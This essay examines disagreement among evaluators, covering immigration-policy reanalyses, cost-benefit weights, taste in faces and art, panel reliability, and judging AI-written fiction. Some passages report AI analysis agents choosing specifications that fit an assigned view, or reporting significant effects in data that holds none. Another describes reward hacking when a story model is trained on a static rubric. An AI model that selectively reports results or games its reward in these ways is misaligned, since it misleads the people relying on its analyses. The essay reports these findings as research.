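*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a broader study, supports a middle view. For each of 100 published papers, at least five analysts reanalysed one claim. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same numerical result as the original, but 74% reached the same conclusion and just 2% found the opposite effect. Findings from experiments held up better than findings from observational data, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *Same Data, Different Results*. Much policy research has to rely on observational data, because governments rarely assign taxes or immigrants to places at random.

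### Did the researchers' politics matter?

If researchers' values shape their estimates, the weights affect the part of the judgement that was supposed to be factual. Before the analysis, Breznau and colleagues asked their participants whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, and they found no significant link between the answers and the results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the data and did find one. They argue that ideology affects estimates through the teams' choice of model, so the earlier analysis hid the link by controlling for that choice. In the reanalysis, pro-immigration teams found more positive effects than anti-immigration teams, and five design choices accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. Other participants, who ranked the models without knowing whose they were, gave lower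 marks to both groups than to moderate teams.

Auspurg and Brüderl disputed this too. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026), they say that the way Borjas and Breznau coded academic disciplines effectively dropped 80 estimates by four teams that went against the ideology hypothesis, and that the effect is no longer significant when those estimates are restored. They also found no significant effect in 81 alternative specifications, according to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that quotes their comment at length. Borjas and Breznau reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that the charge of a coding error is false, and they stand by their conclusions.

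The evidence for an ideological effect in these data is therefore weak. Borjas and Breznau report that the raw differences between the groups are small and become large only after adjusting for the researchers' disciplines. There may be good reasons for that adjustment, but a result that depends on it gives little support to a general claim about biased research. The dispute is also an example of the problem it concerns, since four experts with the same 1,253 estimates disagree because they made different modelling choices.

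### AI analysts on the same data

In 2026 several research groups gave the immigration question to AI agents that write and run their own analysis code. Researchers can change an agent's stated beliefs and keep everything else the same, which they cannot do with human teams. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told some agents that they held pro-immigration views and others that they held anti-immigration views. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The two groups' results were nearly identical at first but diverged as the agents tried more models, and each agent then tended to report a model that suited its assigned view. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the one Miao and colleagues calculated for the human teams. A smaller gap appeared even when the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had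 no real connection with attitudes.

Reviewers mostly could not tell that anything was wrong. Miao and colleagues ran the same experiment on three other questions, including whether coffee is good for health, and an AI reviewer passed 86% of all the reports. Human experts reviewed 40 of them, and most found no major error in 31. Most of the reports, then, described a reasonable analysis. The problem was how the agent had chosen it from the 100 it tried, which a reviewer can't check from the finished report alone.

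Newer models do not seem to follow assigned beliefs in this way. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reproduced the effect with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Miao and colleagues had used, but did not find it with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that giving two other agents an anti-immigration outlook changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. However, a direct instruction to look for results that supported the hypothesis raised the share of one agent's runs that endorsed it from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. The agent did this mostly by leaving out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict.

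The newer agents still favour significant results. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna for a compelling finding in simulated data that contained no real effects, it reported a significant one in 97 of 99 datasets. They propose a check that works because an agent, unlike a person, can repeat an analysis with no memory of the first attempt. On the immigration data, they reran the agent on 1,000 random subsets of countries. It chose its original analysis in 79 of the 500 subsets where that analysis looked at least as significant as before, but in only 32 of the 500 where it looked less significant. Correcting for this preference raised the p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, from 0.012 to 0.030. The finding remained significant, but the evidence for it was weaker than the agent had reported.

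AI analysts also disagree on other questions. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, collected nearly 5,000 analyses of three other datasets. Although they specified in advance which quantity to estimate, separate runs often reached opposite conclusions. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents tested six hypotheses about financial markets and disagreed roughly as much as human teams had. Much of that disagreement was between models, each of which favoured particular measures. Someone who asks one model the same question many times may therefore get consistent answers that another model would not give.

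The factual part of a policy judgement is therefore harder to check than it first appears, but it isn't a matter of taste. Researchers can show that an estimate was wrong by specifying the question more tightly, running an experiment, collecting new data or repeating the analysis.

### Cost-benefit analysis

Governments often have to decide on a policy before people have settled the facts or agreed on how much each effect should count. Many use cost-benefit analysis, which is an installed predicate, a test that works because an authority has told its officials to use it. An analyst lists a policy's effects, predicts their size in each future year and converts them into money, usually by estimating what the people affected would pay to get or avoid them. The analyst then discounts later effects, adds everything up and recommends the policy if the total is above zero.

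Once officials have fixed the forecasts and prices, anyone can recheck the sum, much as they could check a sudoku solution or a proof. The test also supplies the stopping rule that Rittel and Webber found missing, because discounting makes distant effects too small to matter. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $1 billion of flood damage a century from now counts as about $52 million today, but at 7% it counts as little more than $1 million. US agencies have for years had guidance to use both rates, and a policy that prevents the flood may pass the test at 3% and fail it at 7%.

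Cost-benefit analyses put a price on deaths using the value of a statistical life, which economists often estimate from wages. If workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year for $1,000 more in annual pay, 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death, so the value is $10 million. Suppose a rule on lorry brakes would cost $500 million a year and prevent 45 deaths a year. At $10 million per life, the benefits are $450 million and the rule fails, but at $12 million they are $540 million and it passes. US agencies generally use figures above $10 million, while British transport officials use around £2 million, so the same forecast can lead to different decisions in the two countries. Better wage data would give a more accurate estimate of how much pay workers accept for risk, but it would not show that a government should value lives this way, especially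 since poor people may take dangerous jobs because they have few alternatives.

Distributional weights raise a similar problem. A standard cost-benefit analysis counts a dollar the same whoever receives it, although most people think an extra dollar matters more to someone poor. A common correction is to multiply each person's gains and losses by (m/y)^ε, where y is the person's income, m is the median income and ε sets how quickly the value of money falls as people get richer. Suppose a bus scheme brings $100 million in benefits to people on half the median income and costs people on twice the median $150 million. With ε = 0, everyone's dollars count equally and the scheme loses $50 million. With ε = 1.3, the figure in British Treasury guidance, the benefits count as $246 million and the costs as $61 million, so the scheme passes. It passes for any ε above about 0.29.

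Evidence about how people's wellbeing changes with income bears on ε, but whether a government should weight its citizens' gains in this way is a political question. In 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget allowed agencies to use such weights, with ε set at 1.4. In January 2025, although nobody had found a mistake in the arithmetic, President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 guidance, which had told agencies to describe distributional effects separately.

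Critics such as Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, who wrote *Priceless* (2004), object that pricing lives and nature makes moral choices look technical, and that effects without a price tend to be left out of the total. Rittel and Webber had a related worry that leaving policy to experts might make the reasons for a decision more explicit without improving its results.

Defenders reply that governments cannot avoid weights. An official who rejects the brake rule is declining to spend about $11 million per life saved, whether or not anyone writes that down. Writing the number down at least lets other people criticise it. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency published an analysis that valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than younger people's. Campaigners called this a "senior death discount", and after a public outcry the agency stopped using it. An official who had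 cared less about older people without giving a number would have been much harder to challenge.

This is a good argument for publishing the weights, but not for believing that the published ones are right. It also works only if outsiders can find the weights and change them. An agency could help by reporting the brake rule's cost and the deaths it would prevent before converting anything into money, along with the value per life at which the rule breaks even. People who disagree about what a life is worth could then check the same calculation.

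## How much evaluators disagree, and about what

Two readers may rank the same poems differently because they apply different tests, or because one of them was tired. Noise is variation in ratings that the same evaluator would not repeat. It gives no reason to doubt that there is a single test, since tired people also make mistakes when they check a sudoku. To tell noise from lasting disagreement, researchers have to have the same people rate the same works more than once.

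### Telling taste from noise

Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, worked out a way to do this for ratings of attractive faces. The method treats each rating as a sum of parts. Leaving out some small terms, when judge j rates work i on occasion t,

rating = m + sᵢ + gⱼ + pᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₜ

Here m is the average of all the ratings, sᵢ is how much more or less judges as a group like work i than the average work, and gⱼ is how generous judge j is in general. pᵢⱼ is how much more or less judge j likes work i than those three numbers predict, and eᵢⱼₜ is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. The variance of s measures shared taste, the variance of p measures private taste, and the variance of e measures noise.

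Suppose most people give a sonnet 4 out of 7 and one reader gives it 7. If that reader gives it 7 again a week later, the gap is probably personal taste. If the second score is 3, the first was mostly noise. One score per person isn't enough to separate the two. For this reason, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studies existing votes and prizes, combines noise and personal taste into a single leftover term.

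Hönekopp's main measure is private taste as a share of the taste that repeats:

private share = var(p) / (var(p) + var(s))

Generosity is harder to classify, because a judge who scores everything two points low may like everything less or may just use the scale differently. Hönekopp therefore also reports a version that counts generosity as private taste, which gives higher figures. The method can also overstate how stable judges' taste is, because they may remember last week's scores. And if a reader comes to admire a poem between the two sessions, for good reasons, the method counts the change as noise.

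Asking people to rate the same thing twice also shows how much agreement we could hope for. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's judgements of the gender of unfamiliar faces correlated 0.87 with their own earlier judgements and 0.79 with other people's, so they disagreed with others only a little more than with themselves. For judgements of how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. Noise explains some of the disagreement about dominance, and private taste explains much of the rest.

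### Faces, scenes and paintings

In Hönekopp's experiments, private and shared taste mattered about equally in judgments of facial attractiveness. In the first, 31 people rated 77 faces twice, a week apart. Two judges' ratings correlated about 0.40 on average, while a judge's two sets of ratings correlated 0.74. The share of private taste was 49%, compared with 56% in a second experiment with faces and judges of several ethnicities and 44% in a third with 100 students.

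Private taste matters more for abstract art. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used the same method with 95 women, who rated 100 male faces and 100 abstract paintings. The results for those who rated by their own taste were:

| Share of the variance in ratings | Faces | Abstract paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 45% | 16% |
| Private taste | 26% | 47% |
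| Noise | 18% | 23% |
| Generosity | 10% | 13% |

The private share was therefore 36% for faces and 74% for paintings. Ratings of paintings were only slightly noisier, so carelessness does not explain the difference.

Leder and colleagues told the other half of the women to ignore their own taste and rate as people in general would. For faces, this group's average scores correlated 0.98 with those of the women who gave their own opinions, but for paintings the correlation was only 0.64. The women seem to have had a good idea of which faces other people find attractive, but a much poorer one of which abstract paintings other people like.

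Other studies have found similar differences using more kinds of image. *Beauty and the beholder* (Vessel and Rubin, 2010) compared photographs of real scenes with abstract images. Agreement between observers was 46% for the scenes and 20% for the abstract images, according to *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022). *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) tested more categories. Chamberlain reports agreement of 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for art, although people were about equally consistent with themselves in every category. The pattern also held when people had to press keys rapidly to keep an image on the screen, according to *Beautiful nature* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2018), so it does not depend on how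 people use a rating scale.

Vessel and colleagues suggest that people agree about faces and landscapes because these matter to everyone's daily life in similar ways, which buildings and paintings do not. Shared meanings may also contribute, since Schepman, Rodway and colleagues found that students agreed more about representational paintings than about abstract ones. But abstract art is an extreme case, and most participants in these experiments were not experts. Critics who know the history of a style might agree more.

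### Reliable panels of people who disagree

Creativity researchers often report much higher agreement, even for art. Many of them use the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile developed. As *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* describes it, people with experience in a field rate a set of works independently and in random order. They compare the works with each other rather than with an outside standard, and score qualities such as technical quality and aesthetic appeal as well as creativity. Researchers have used the technique in hundreds of studies, according to *Anodal tDCS to Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Performance*, an experiment on jazz improvisers. In *Controlling stimulus ambiguity reduces spurious creative ideation variance*, for example, four raters scored the originality of people's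 ideas for using objects, with a reliability of 0.93 out of 1.

After correcting for chance, experts' pass-or-fail verdicts on stories are about as consistent as the NeurIPS committees' decisions, though they look much less so. In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had creative-writing experts apply 14 yes-or-no tests to 48 short stories. Researchers usually measure this sort of agreement with kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Expert tests of stories produce a kappa of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. The NeurIPS committees agreed 77% of the time when chance would give 62.5%, which is a kappa of about 0.39.

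These results conflict less than they seem to, because kappa measures agreement between individual judges, while the reliability of a panel applies to its average score. It is the correlation we would expect between this panel's averages and those of another panel of the same size. If the ratings of two judges correlate at r on average, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k judges:

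R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.3 and ten judges, R = 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81. (A kappa of 0.3 can go into the formula directly if the judges all pass the same share of works, because kappa then equals the correlation between their verdicts.)

To see where 0.81 comes from, suppose that each judge's ratings have a variance of 1. A correlation of 0.3 means that the judges share 0.3 of this variance, and the other 0.7 is private taste or noise. Averaging ten judges' ratings keeps the shared 0.3 but cuts the rest to 0.07, because their individual differences mostly cancel out. The reliability of the average is then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.07).

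Individual judges still disagree as much as before. If ratings follow a bell curve, two of these judges will put a random pair of works in the same order only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, while two separate panels of ten will do so about 80% of the time. A reward model trained on panel averages could therefore predict another panel's ratings quite well but would predict another individual's badly.

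A large enough panel will be reliable even if its members barely agree. Hönekopp points out that 80 judges whose ratings correlate at only 0.10 have a reliability of 0.90. Leder and colleagues' ratings of abstract paintings had a reliability of 0.92, although two women's ratings correlated at only about 0.2.

But some panels are reliable because their members do agree. Solving the formula for the average correlation between two judges gives r = R / (k − (k − 1)R), which is 0.77 for the four raters of original ideas. In *Measuring creative imagery abilities*, four judges scored 100 drawings, and the correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.53 to 0.88. The first group had a description of what each score meant, and the second had trained with a scoring manual. Some of their agreement may therefore come from learning the same definition rather than from already having the same taste.

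Experts can also fail to agree under Amabile's procedure. In *Relationships among creativity indices*, five experts and teachers rated haiku by undergraduates, and the reliability of their average was below 0.20. By the formula, the agreement between two of these experts is below 0.05. The researchers left the haiku ratings out of their analysis, and if others do the same, published figures will overstate how well experts usually agree. *Generative AI configurations across creative phases* reports such results better, with separate coefficients for a single expert and for the panel of three.

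### Professional designers

Professionals disagree about creative work too. For *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) recruited 28 professionals from 13 countries to judge AI-generated adverts, brand images, product videos, web pages and desktop apps. Contra, a marketplace for freelancers, ran the study. It also offers AI companies feedback from its members (Contra, *Introducing the Creative Arena*), so it has a commercial interest in showing that professional judgement is worth paying for.

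The study used 93 prompts covering early ideas, mock-ups and final refinements. Four models answered each prompt, and the evaluators chose the better output in every pair. They also rated each output from 1 to 5 for prompt adherence, usability and visual appeal. Hopkins and colleagues report 5,940 pairwise judgements and 5,940 ratings, although their description of the released dataset lists 3,174 judgements and 2,116 ratings.

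They report that evaluators agreed consistently more about prompt adherence than about visual appeal, as they had predicted, but they give no coefficient for each scale. They had expected agreement about usability to fall in between. The three scales also overlap a good deal. By the refinement stage, the scores for usability and visual appeal correlated at 0.82, so evaluators either found the usable designs attractive or did not separate the two questions.

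The coefficients they do give are for stages of work. Kendall's W measures how similarly a group ranks a set of options, and it is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking. Five judges who ranked at random would score 0.2 on average, and Hopkins and colleagues had five evaluators for each of these two kinds of work:

| Kendall's W | Ideas | Mock-ups | Refinements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.549 |
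| Landing pages | 0.484 | 0.293 | 0.333 |

Evaluators agreed more about adverts as the work neared completion, because they were increasingly judging things like contrast and legibility. Typography came up in 3% of comments on early adverts and about 34% of comments on refinements. With landing pages, the web pages that visitors see first, evaluators agreed less as the work progressed. At first Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly ahead, winning 80% of its comparisons. By the last stage all four models made acceptable pages, and evaluators more often explained their choices by personal preference.

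Hopkins and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha for each model at each stage. On this measure, too, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The 60 values run from −0.13 to 0.77, with a median of about 0.14. They are very low even for the early landing pages, where evaluators clearly preferred Claude's work. These findings can both be true, since people may agree on which model made better pages but disagree about which of that model's pages is best.

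One evaluator thought the image in an advert was stylish, like luxury fashion photography, while another thought it was heavy and looked cheap. Hopkins and colleagues attribute such differences to taste rather than measurement error. The comments make this plausible, but no evaluator rated the same output twice, so we can't tell from the coefficients how much of the disagreement was noise.

### Stories with middling averages

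An average rating can hide disagreement. In *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (Sathya, Huang and Cheng, January 2026), 115 people each read one of 12 short stories by Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and rated its creativity from 1 to 7. Readers mostly agreed about stories that averaged above 5.5 but disagreed much more about those that averaged between 3.5 and 5.5. The correlation between a story's average and the spread of its ratings was −0.71. When a story averaged 4.5, its readers had often disagreed about it rather than all finding it mediocre.

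Readers then answered 11 detailed questions about the story and rated its creativity again. The pattern was just as strong, with a correlation of −0.74, so thinking harder did not remove it. The answers also suggest that people judge creativity and enjoyment by different criteria. Empathy with the characters was the best predictor of how much readers enjoyed a story, but it was almost unrelated to how creative they thought the story was.

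Some of the pattern may come from the rating scale, because ratings can't spread far when their average is close to the maximum of 7. If the average is m, the variance can be at most (7 − m)(m − 1), so the largest possible standard deviation falls from about 3.0 at an average of 4.5 to 1.7 at 6.5. Each story also had only about ten readers, who rated it in a single session, so private taste and noise are mixed together.

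Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024), in *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, avoided the problem with the scale by comparing images with nearly the same average rating. Four images, including a bull terrier and a plate of tacos, averaged between 3.5 and 4 out of 7 for beauty, but most of their ratings were either high or low. Four others, including a farm and a bookshop, had similar averages because most people rated them near the middle. An average of 3.7 can therefore reflect either broad agreement or a split between high and low ratings. Pombo and colleagues had looked for extreme examples, so their results don't show how common such splits are.

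### Arguments and grant applications

Experts also disagree about the quality of political arguments. In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (2017), Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts score 320 arguments from online debates about questions such as whether to ban plastic water bottles. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.5 for overall quality but only about half that for emotional appeal. The experts judged how well people had argued, and two people can agree that a case for a ban is well argued but disagree about whether there should be one.

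People may agree even less when they have to reach a conclusion about policy evidence. If you picked two verdicts at random from the 73 teams that studied immigration and social policy, they would match only about 45% of the time. The question was factual, so this figure excludes disagreement about what a government should value.

Officials who distribute public money often rely on expert panels. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. They found no agreement among reviewers about which applications were better. All 25 had eventually won funding, some only after revision, so reviewers might have agreed much more if the set had included hopeless applications.

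### Faults, extremes and the works in between

Hönekopp tested how much the choice of works matters by splitting the faces from each experiment into a half with middling average scores and a half with high or low ones. The private share of taste was 84% for the middling faces and 35% for the others. Private taste varied about as much in both halves, with a variance of 0.64 for the middling faces and 0.68 for the others. Shared taste varied much less among the middling faces, with a variance of 0.13 compared with 1.26. The private share was therefore higher for the middling faces because they differed less in general appeal, not because people had stronger personal preferences about them.

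This is partly true by construction, since faces with similar average ratings cannot differ much in average appeal. But it shows that judges can agree about extremes and disagree about everything else without changing their criteria. Suppose the judges whose ratings correlate at 0.3 compare a work two standard deviations above average in shared appeal with one two standard deviations below. If their ratings follow a bell curve, any one judge will prefer the first about 97% of the time. If the two works have equal shared appeal, each judge is equally likely to prefer either one.

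In most of the evidence on creative work, people tend to agree when a work has an obvious fault, such as unreadable text, or when one work is much better than another, and they disagree more about competent works. Agreement may also be stronger about bad works than about good ones. In *Female Facial Attractiveness Assessed from Three-Dimensional Contour Lines by University Students*, students' scores varied less for the ten least attractive faces than for the ten most attractive. The story study found the clearest agreement about the best stories, but it cannot test whether people agree more about bad fiction, because none of the groups it compared had an average below 3.5.

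The haiku experts were an exception, as they hardly agreed at all although they were judging student work, which usually varies in quality. The designers did not always agree about weak work either. They agreed most (alpha = 0.77) about brand mock-ups by the model Flux 2 Max, which scored lowest in its group on prompt adherence and usability. But alpha was only −0.07 for Qwen 3.5's early ideas for desktop apps, which scored lowest in their group on all three scales. Evaluators may agree that a set of designs is poor and still disagree about which is worst.

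## What survives when each evaluator has a different standard

Someone whose taste in poems nobody shares can still tell which poems they like, and will probably find that easier than writing one they like. We can write evaluator i's test as an evaluator-relative predicate Rᵢ(x, y), where x is the task and y is the proposed answer. People who have to decide together can combine their separate tests into a joint one.

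### Joint tests

Suppose each of n evaluators has an explicit test that is quick to apply. One possible joint test is "all accept", which y passes if R₁(x, y) through Rₙ(x, y) all hold. Another is "at least k accept". A checker can apply either one by running the n tests and counting the passes. If each test takes a minute, the joint test for 20 evaluators takes about 20 minutes. Deciding whether any answer passes is therefore still in NP.

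Combining tests can even make producing harder relative to checking. A committee might have to settle many yes-or-no features of a new building. Each member submits three wishes about different features, such as a lift, no car park and a roof garden, and accepts any plan that grants at least one of them. Pleasing one member is easy, and anyone can check whether a plan pleases them all by going down the list. But finding a plan that pleases them all is 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in NP. In the worst case, every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of features.

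Disagreement alone therefore doesn't remove the formal asymmetry, but it does remove any guarantee that an answer exists. Suppose the building has only three features to settle and the committee has eight members, each with a different one of the eight possible sets of wishes. Every plan then grants at least one wish to seven members and none to the eighth, so no plan passes "all accept", even though each member's own test is easy to pass.

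In the same example, every plan passes "at least seven accept", so the result depends entirely on which joint test the committee uses. The evaluators' separate tests give no reason to prefer one joint test over another. A joint rule is sensible here if its result isn't fixed in advance and an extra yes never turns a pass into a fail. Two evaluators have four sensible rules: both must accept, either may accept, the first decides alone, or the second decides alone. Five evaluators have 7,579. Rankings add another problem, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

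All this assumes that each evaluator can state their test and that it doesn't change as they read.

### Three housing plans

Suppose a city is choosing between three housing plans. A tenants' advocate and a city planner agree on each plan's scores out of 10 for affordability now, housing supply later and low public cost. The advocate weights these criteria 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while the planner uses 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Each accepts any plan with a weighted total of 6 or more.

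| Plan | Affordability now | Supply later | Low public cost | Advocate's total | Planner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 2 | 8 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| Y | 3 | 9 | 4 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Z | 7 | 5 | 2 | 5.6 | 4.8 |

Plan X meets only the advocate's standard, plan Y meets only the planner's, and plan Z meets neither. If both evaluators must accept a plan, the city has none. If one acceptance is enough, the city has two plans and no way to choose between them.

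Averaging the two totals gives X exactly 6.0, which passes, and Y 5.6, which fails. This result depends on treating the advocate and the planner as equals, so averaging is less neutral than it looks. If the planner's total has weight s and the advocate's has weight 1 − s, X scores 7.4 − 2.8s and Y scores 4.4 + 2.4s. X passes if s is at most a half, Y passes if s is at least two-thirds, and neither passes in between.

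Suppose someone proposes plan W, which scores 7, 7 and 5. The advocate's total is 0.6 × 7 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6, and the planner's is also 6.6, because W does equally well on the two criteria they weight differently. A team might need months to find a plan like W, if one exists, but checking that it is acceptable to both takes two short sums.

The advocate and the planner both accepted W without agreeing on weights, although the advocate still prefers X and the planner prefers Y. Other evaluators might reject W. For example, a treasurer who gave cost a weight of 0.6 and the other criteria 0.2 each would score it at 5.8 and reject it.

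### Dominated options and shared faults

W is at least as good as Z on every criterion and better on two, so W dominates Z. With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, W's total exceeds Z's by 2w₂ + 3w₃, which can't be negative unless a weight is. The advocate, the planner and the treasurer can therefore all reject Z in favour of W. People who don't add up scores can do the same, provided they never think worse of a plan for doing better on a criterion.

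Before anyone proposed W, there was no such argument against Z, because neither X nor Y dominates it. An evaluator who gave affordability a weight of 0.55, supply 0.45 and cost 0 would have ranked Z above both X and Y. A producer who proposes better options can therefore settle some disputes that arguing about weights would not.

Dominance settles fewer comparisons as the number of criteria grows. If two plans' scores are independent and never tie, the chance that one plan dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)ᵈ for d criteria, which is 25% for three criteria and about 0.2% for ten. Dominance is probably more common than this in practice, because a competent team tends to do several things well and real scores therefore often rise and fall together. None of X, Y and W dominates another, so choosing between them requires weights.

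The argument also holds only if the list of criteria is complete and evaluators agree on the scores and on which direction is better. If W would destroy a park and Z would not, someone who cares about the park could reasonably prefer Z. A homeowner who wants less building nearby would count extra supply against a plan.

In fiction, it is harder to get readers to agree on whether more of a feature is better. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) describe readers who, like the advocate and the planner in the housing example, each give their own weights to the same features. They measured 17 features of 1,471 stories, such as sentence length and variation in sentiment, and trained a separate model to predict each of 101 readers' preferences. The readers fell into two clusters, one mostly of lay readers and the other mostly of critics and professional writers. The stories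 that experts favoured tended to have a less positive tone and weaker links in meaning between neighbouring sentences. A more positive tone or stronger links are therefore not necessarily better for every reader, so a story cannot dominate another by having more of either.

The two clusters may partly reflect differences between the stories, because lay readers and experts mostly rated different ones. Marco and colleagues also found that models in which features could interact predicted preferences better than simple weighted sums did. For example, a reader might like long sentences in a gloomy story but dislike them in a cheerful one.

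People with different weights can also agree to reject a work for a shared fault, which is a defect that makes it fail every evaluator's test. A housing plan might exceed the city's legal borrowing limit, or a story might break off halfway through a sentence. Any sensible rule for combining the evaluators' tests would reject such a work. Someone who knows only about the shared faults can therefore reject a work on everyone's behalf but can't accept one, because a work with no shared faults may still please nobody. Leike's proposal that a second system should point out flaws for people to confirm applies to shared faults in art and policy.

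Much of the apparent skill of automated judges may come from spotting faults that evaluators agree on. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested this with 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, chosen so that both texts were grammatical, factually accurate and similar in length. Trained annotators had scored one text in each pair higher for qualities such as originality and style. Standard reward models picked that text 52.7% of the time and LLM judges 53.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Reward models have reached 95% on a benchmark that emphasises safety, factual errors and following instructions.

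The remaining preferences were at least partly predictable, because one reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Two other such models scored only 50% to 63%. The average for standard reward models is uncertain, since two models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The annotators also disagreed. A pair needed only two of its three annotators to favour the same text, so a model that perfectly predicted the third annotator would sometimes count as wrong.

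### Measuring the gap in fiction

If a model can recognise better stories than it usually writes, developers could use its judgement to improve its writing. The generation-verification gap measures this difference between recognising and producing, although *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that researchers use the term for several phenomena. One is that models recognise facts more easily than they recall them, which researchers can test because they know the right answers.

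For open-ended work such as fiction, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, start with a quality function Q(x, y), which gives each response y to a prompt x a score from 0 to 1. They then define:

- G, the expected quality of a single response by the model
- V⁽ᴺ⁾, the expected quality of the response that the model picks from N of its own

The gap is V⁽ᴺ⁾ − G, and a model has one if this difference is positive for some N. In the experiments, Q was a rubric score from GPT-5.2, a much stronger model made by OpenAI.

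In a test for a gap between checking and producing, two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, each wrote N stories per prompt. Each model then compared every pair of its own stories, which takes 28 comparisons when N is 8, and picked the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 judged the picked story against other stories for the same prompt. The picked stories won more than half of these contests from N = 2 onwards. Their win rate rose with N and was higher for the larger model throughout.

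Motwani and colleagues also show that, when N is 2, the gap equals μ × ν. μ is the average difference in quality between two of the model's responses, and ν is the judge's chance of picking the better one minus 50%, averaged with more weight on pairs that differ more in quality. If two stories differ by 0.2 on average and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time regardless of the difference, the gap is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The gap is zero if the stories are all equally good or the judge is guessing, and negative if the judge tends to pick the worse story.

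Both μ and ν depend on whose quality function we use. Suppose a model proposes housing plan X half the time and plan Y half the time, and a judge with the advocate's weights picks from two independent proposals. The judge picks X unless both proposals are Y, so X wins three-quarters of the time. The advocate's expected total rises from 5.9 to 6.65, a gap of 0.75. The planner's falls from 5.7 to 5.15, a gap of −0.55, even though the proposals and the judge's choices are the same.

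The best-of-N test therefore shows that the Qwen models could pick stories that are better by GPT-5.2's standard. Readers may have a different standard, and some evidence suggests that models' choices resemble each other more than they resemble people's. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that people had highlighted for their own purposes in 120 web documents with the sentences that 18 models ranked as most important. In a typical document, where each reader and model chose 14 of 70 sentences, two readers had about 4 in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had about 9. Much of this overlap came from the position and length of the sentences. Excluding that part, the two readers shared 0.6 sentences and the two models shared 2.8.

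Highlighting sentences is a different task from judging stories. The smallest models in that study also agreed with each other no more than readers did, so the problem may be less serious for models as small as Qwen3-4B.

### Training on the model's own verdicts

Motwani and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B against a static rubric, with a judge scoring each story on the whole list of criteria at once. The result was reward hacking, in which the score rose almost to its maximum but the model's win rate against its untrained version did not improve consistently. Its stories became more repetitive, and some contained strings of stray symbols. Similarly, when they trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence, performance on that criterion kept improving while overall quality peaked after about 100 training steps and then declined.

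Rubric Curriculum RL, their alternative, uses comparisons instead of scores. The model writes eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs, one criterion at a time. A story's reward on a criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. The method adds a new criterion every 100 steps, starting with whether the story follows the prompt and ending, 12 criteria later, with originality. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. The aim is to change the target before the model learns to exploit it.

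After 1,300 steps of training that compared stories in pairs and added criteria gradually, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's in 73.9% of comparisons on one set of prompts. Training with the static rubric reached 57.5%. Comparing stories in pairs seems to have mattered more than adding criteria gradually. Pairwise comparison on the whole rubric at once reached 69.6%, while adding criteria gradually but scoring stories one by one reached 55.7%. Three random orderings of the criteria did at least as well as the planned one.

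The trained model's stories also won most comparisons when other models were the judges, but by different margins. On another benchmark, the trained model's win rate was 69.3% with GPT-5.2 as judge, 65.4% with DeepSeek V3.2 and 59.2% with Claude 4.5 Opus. When Claude scored stories individually against a rubric, the trained model scored slightly lower than the untrained one, 40.0 against 40.8.

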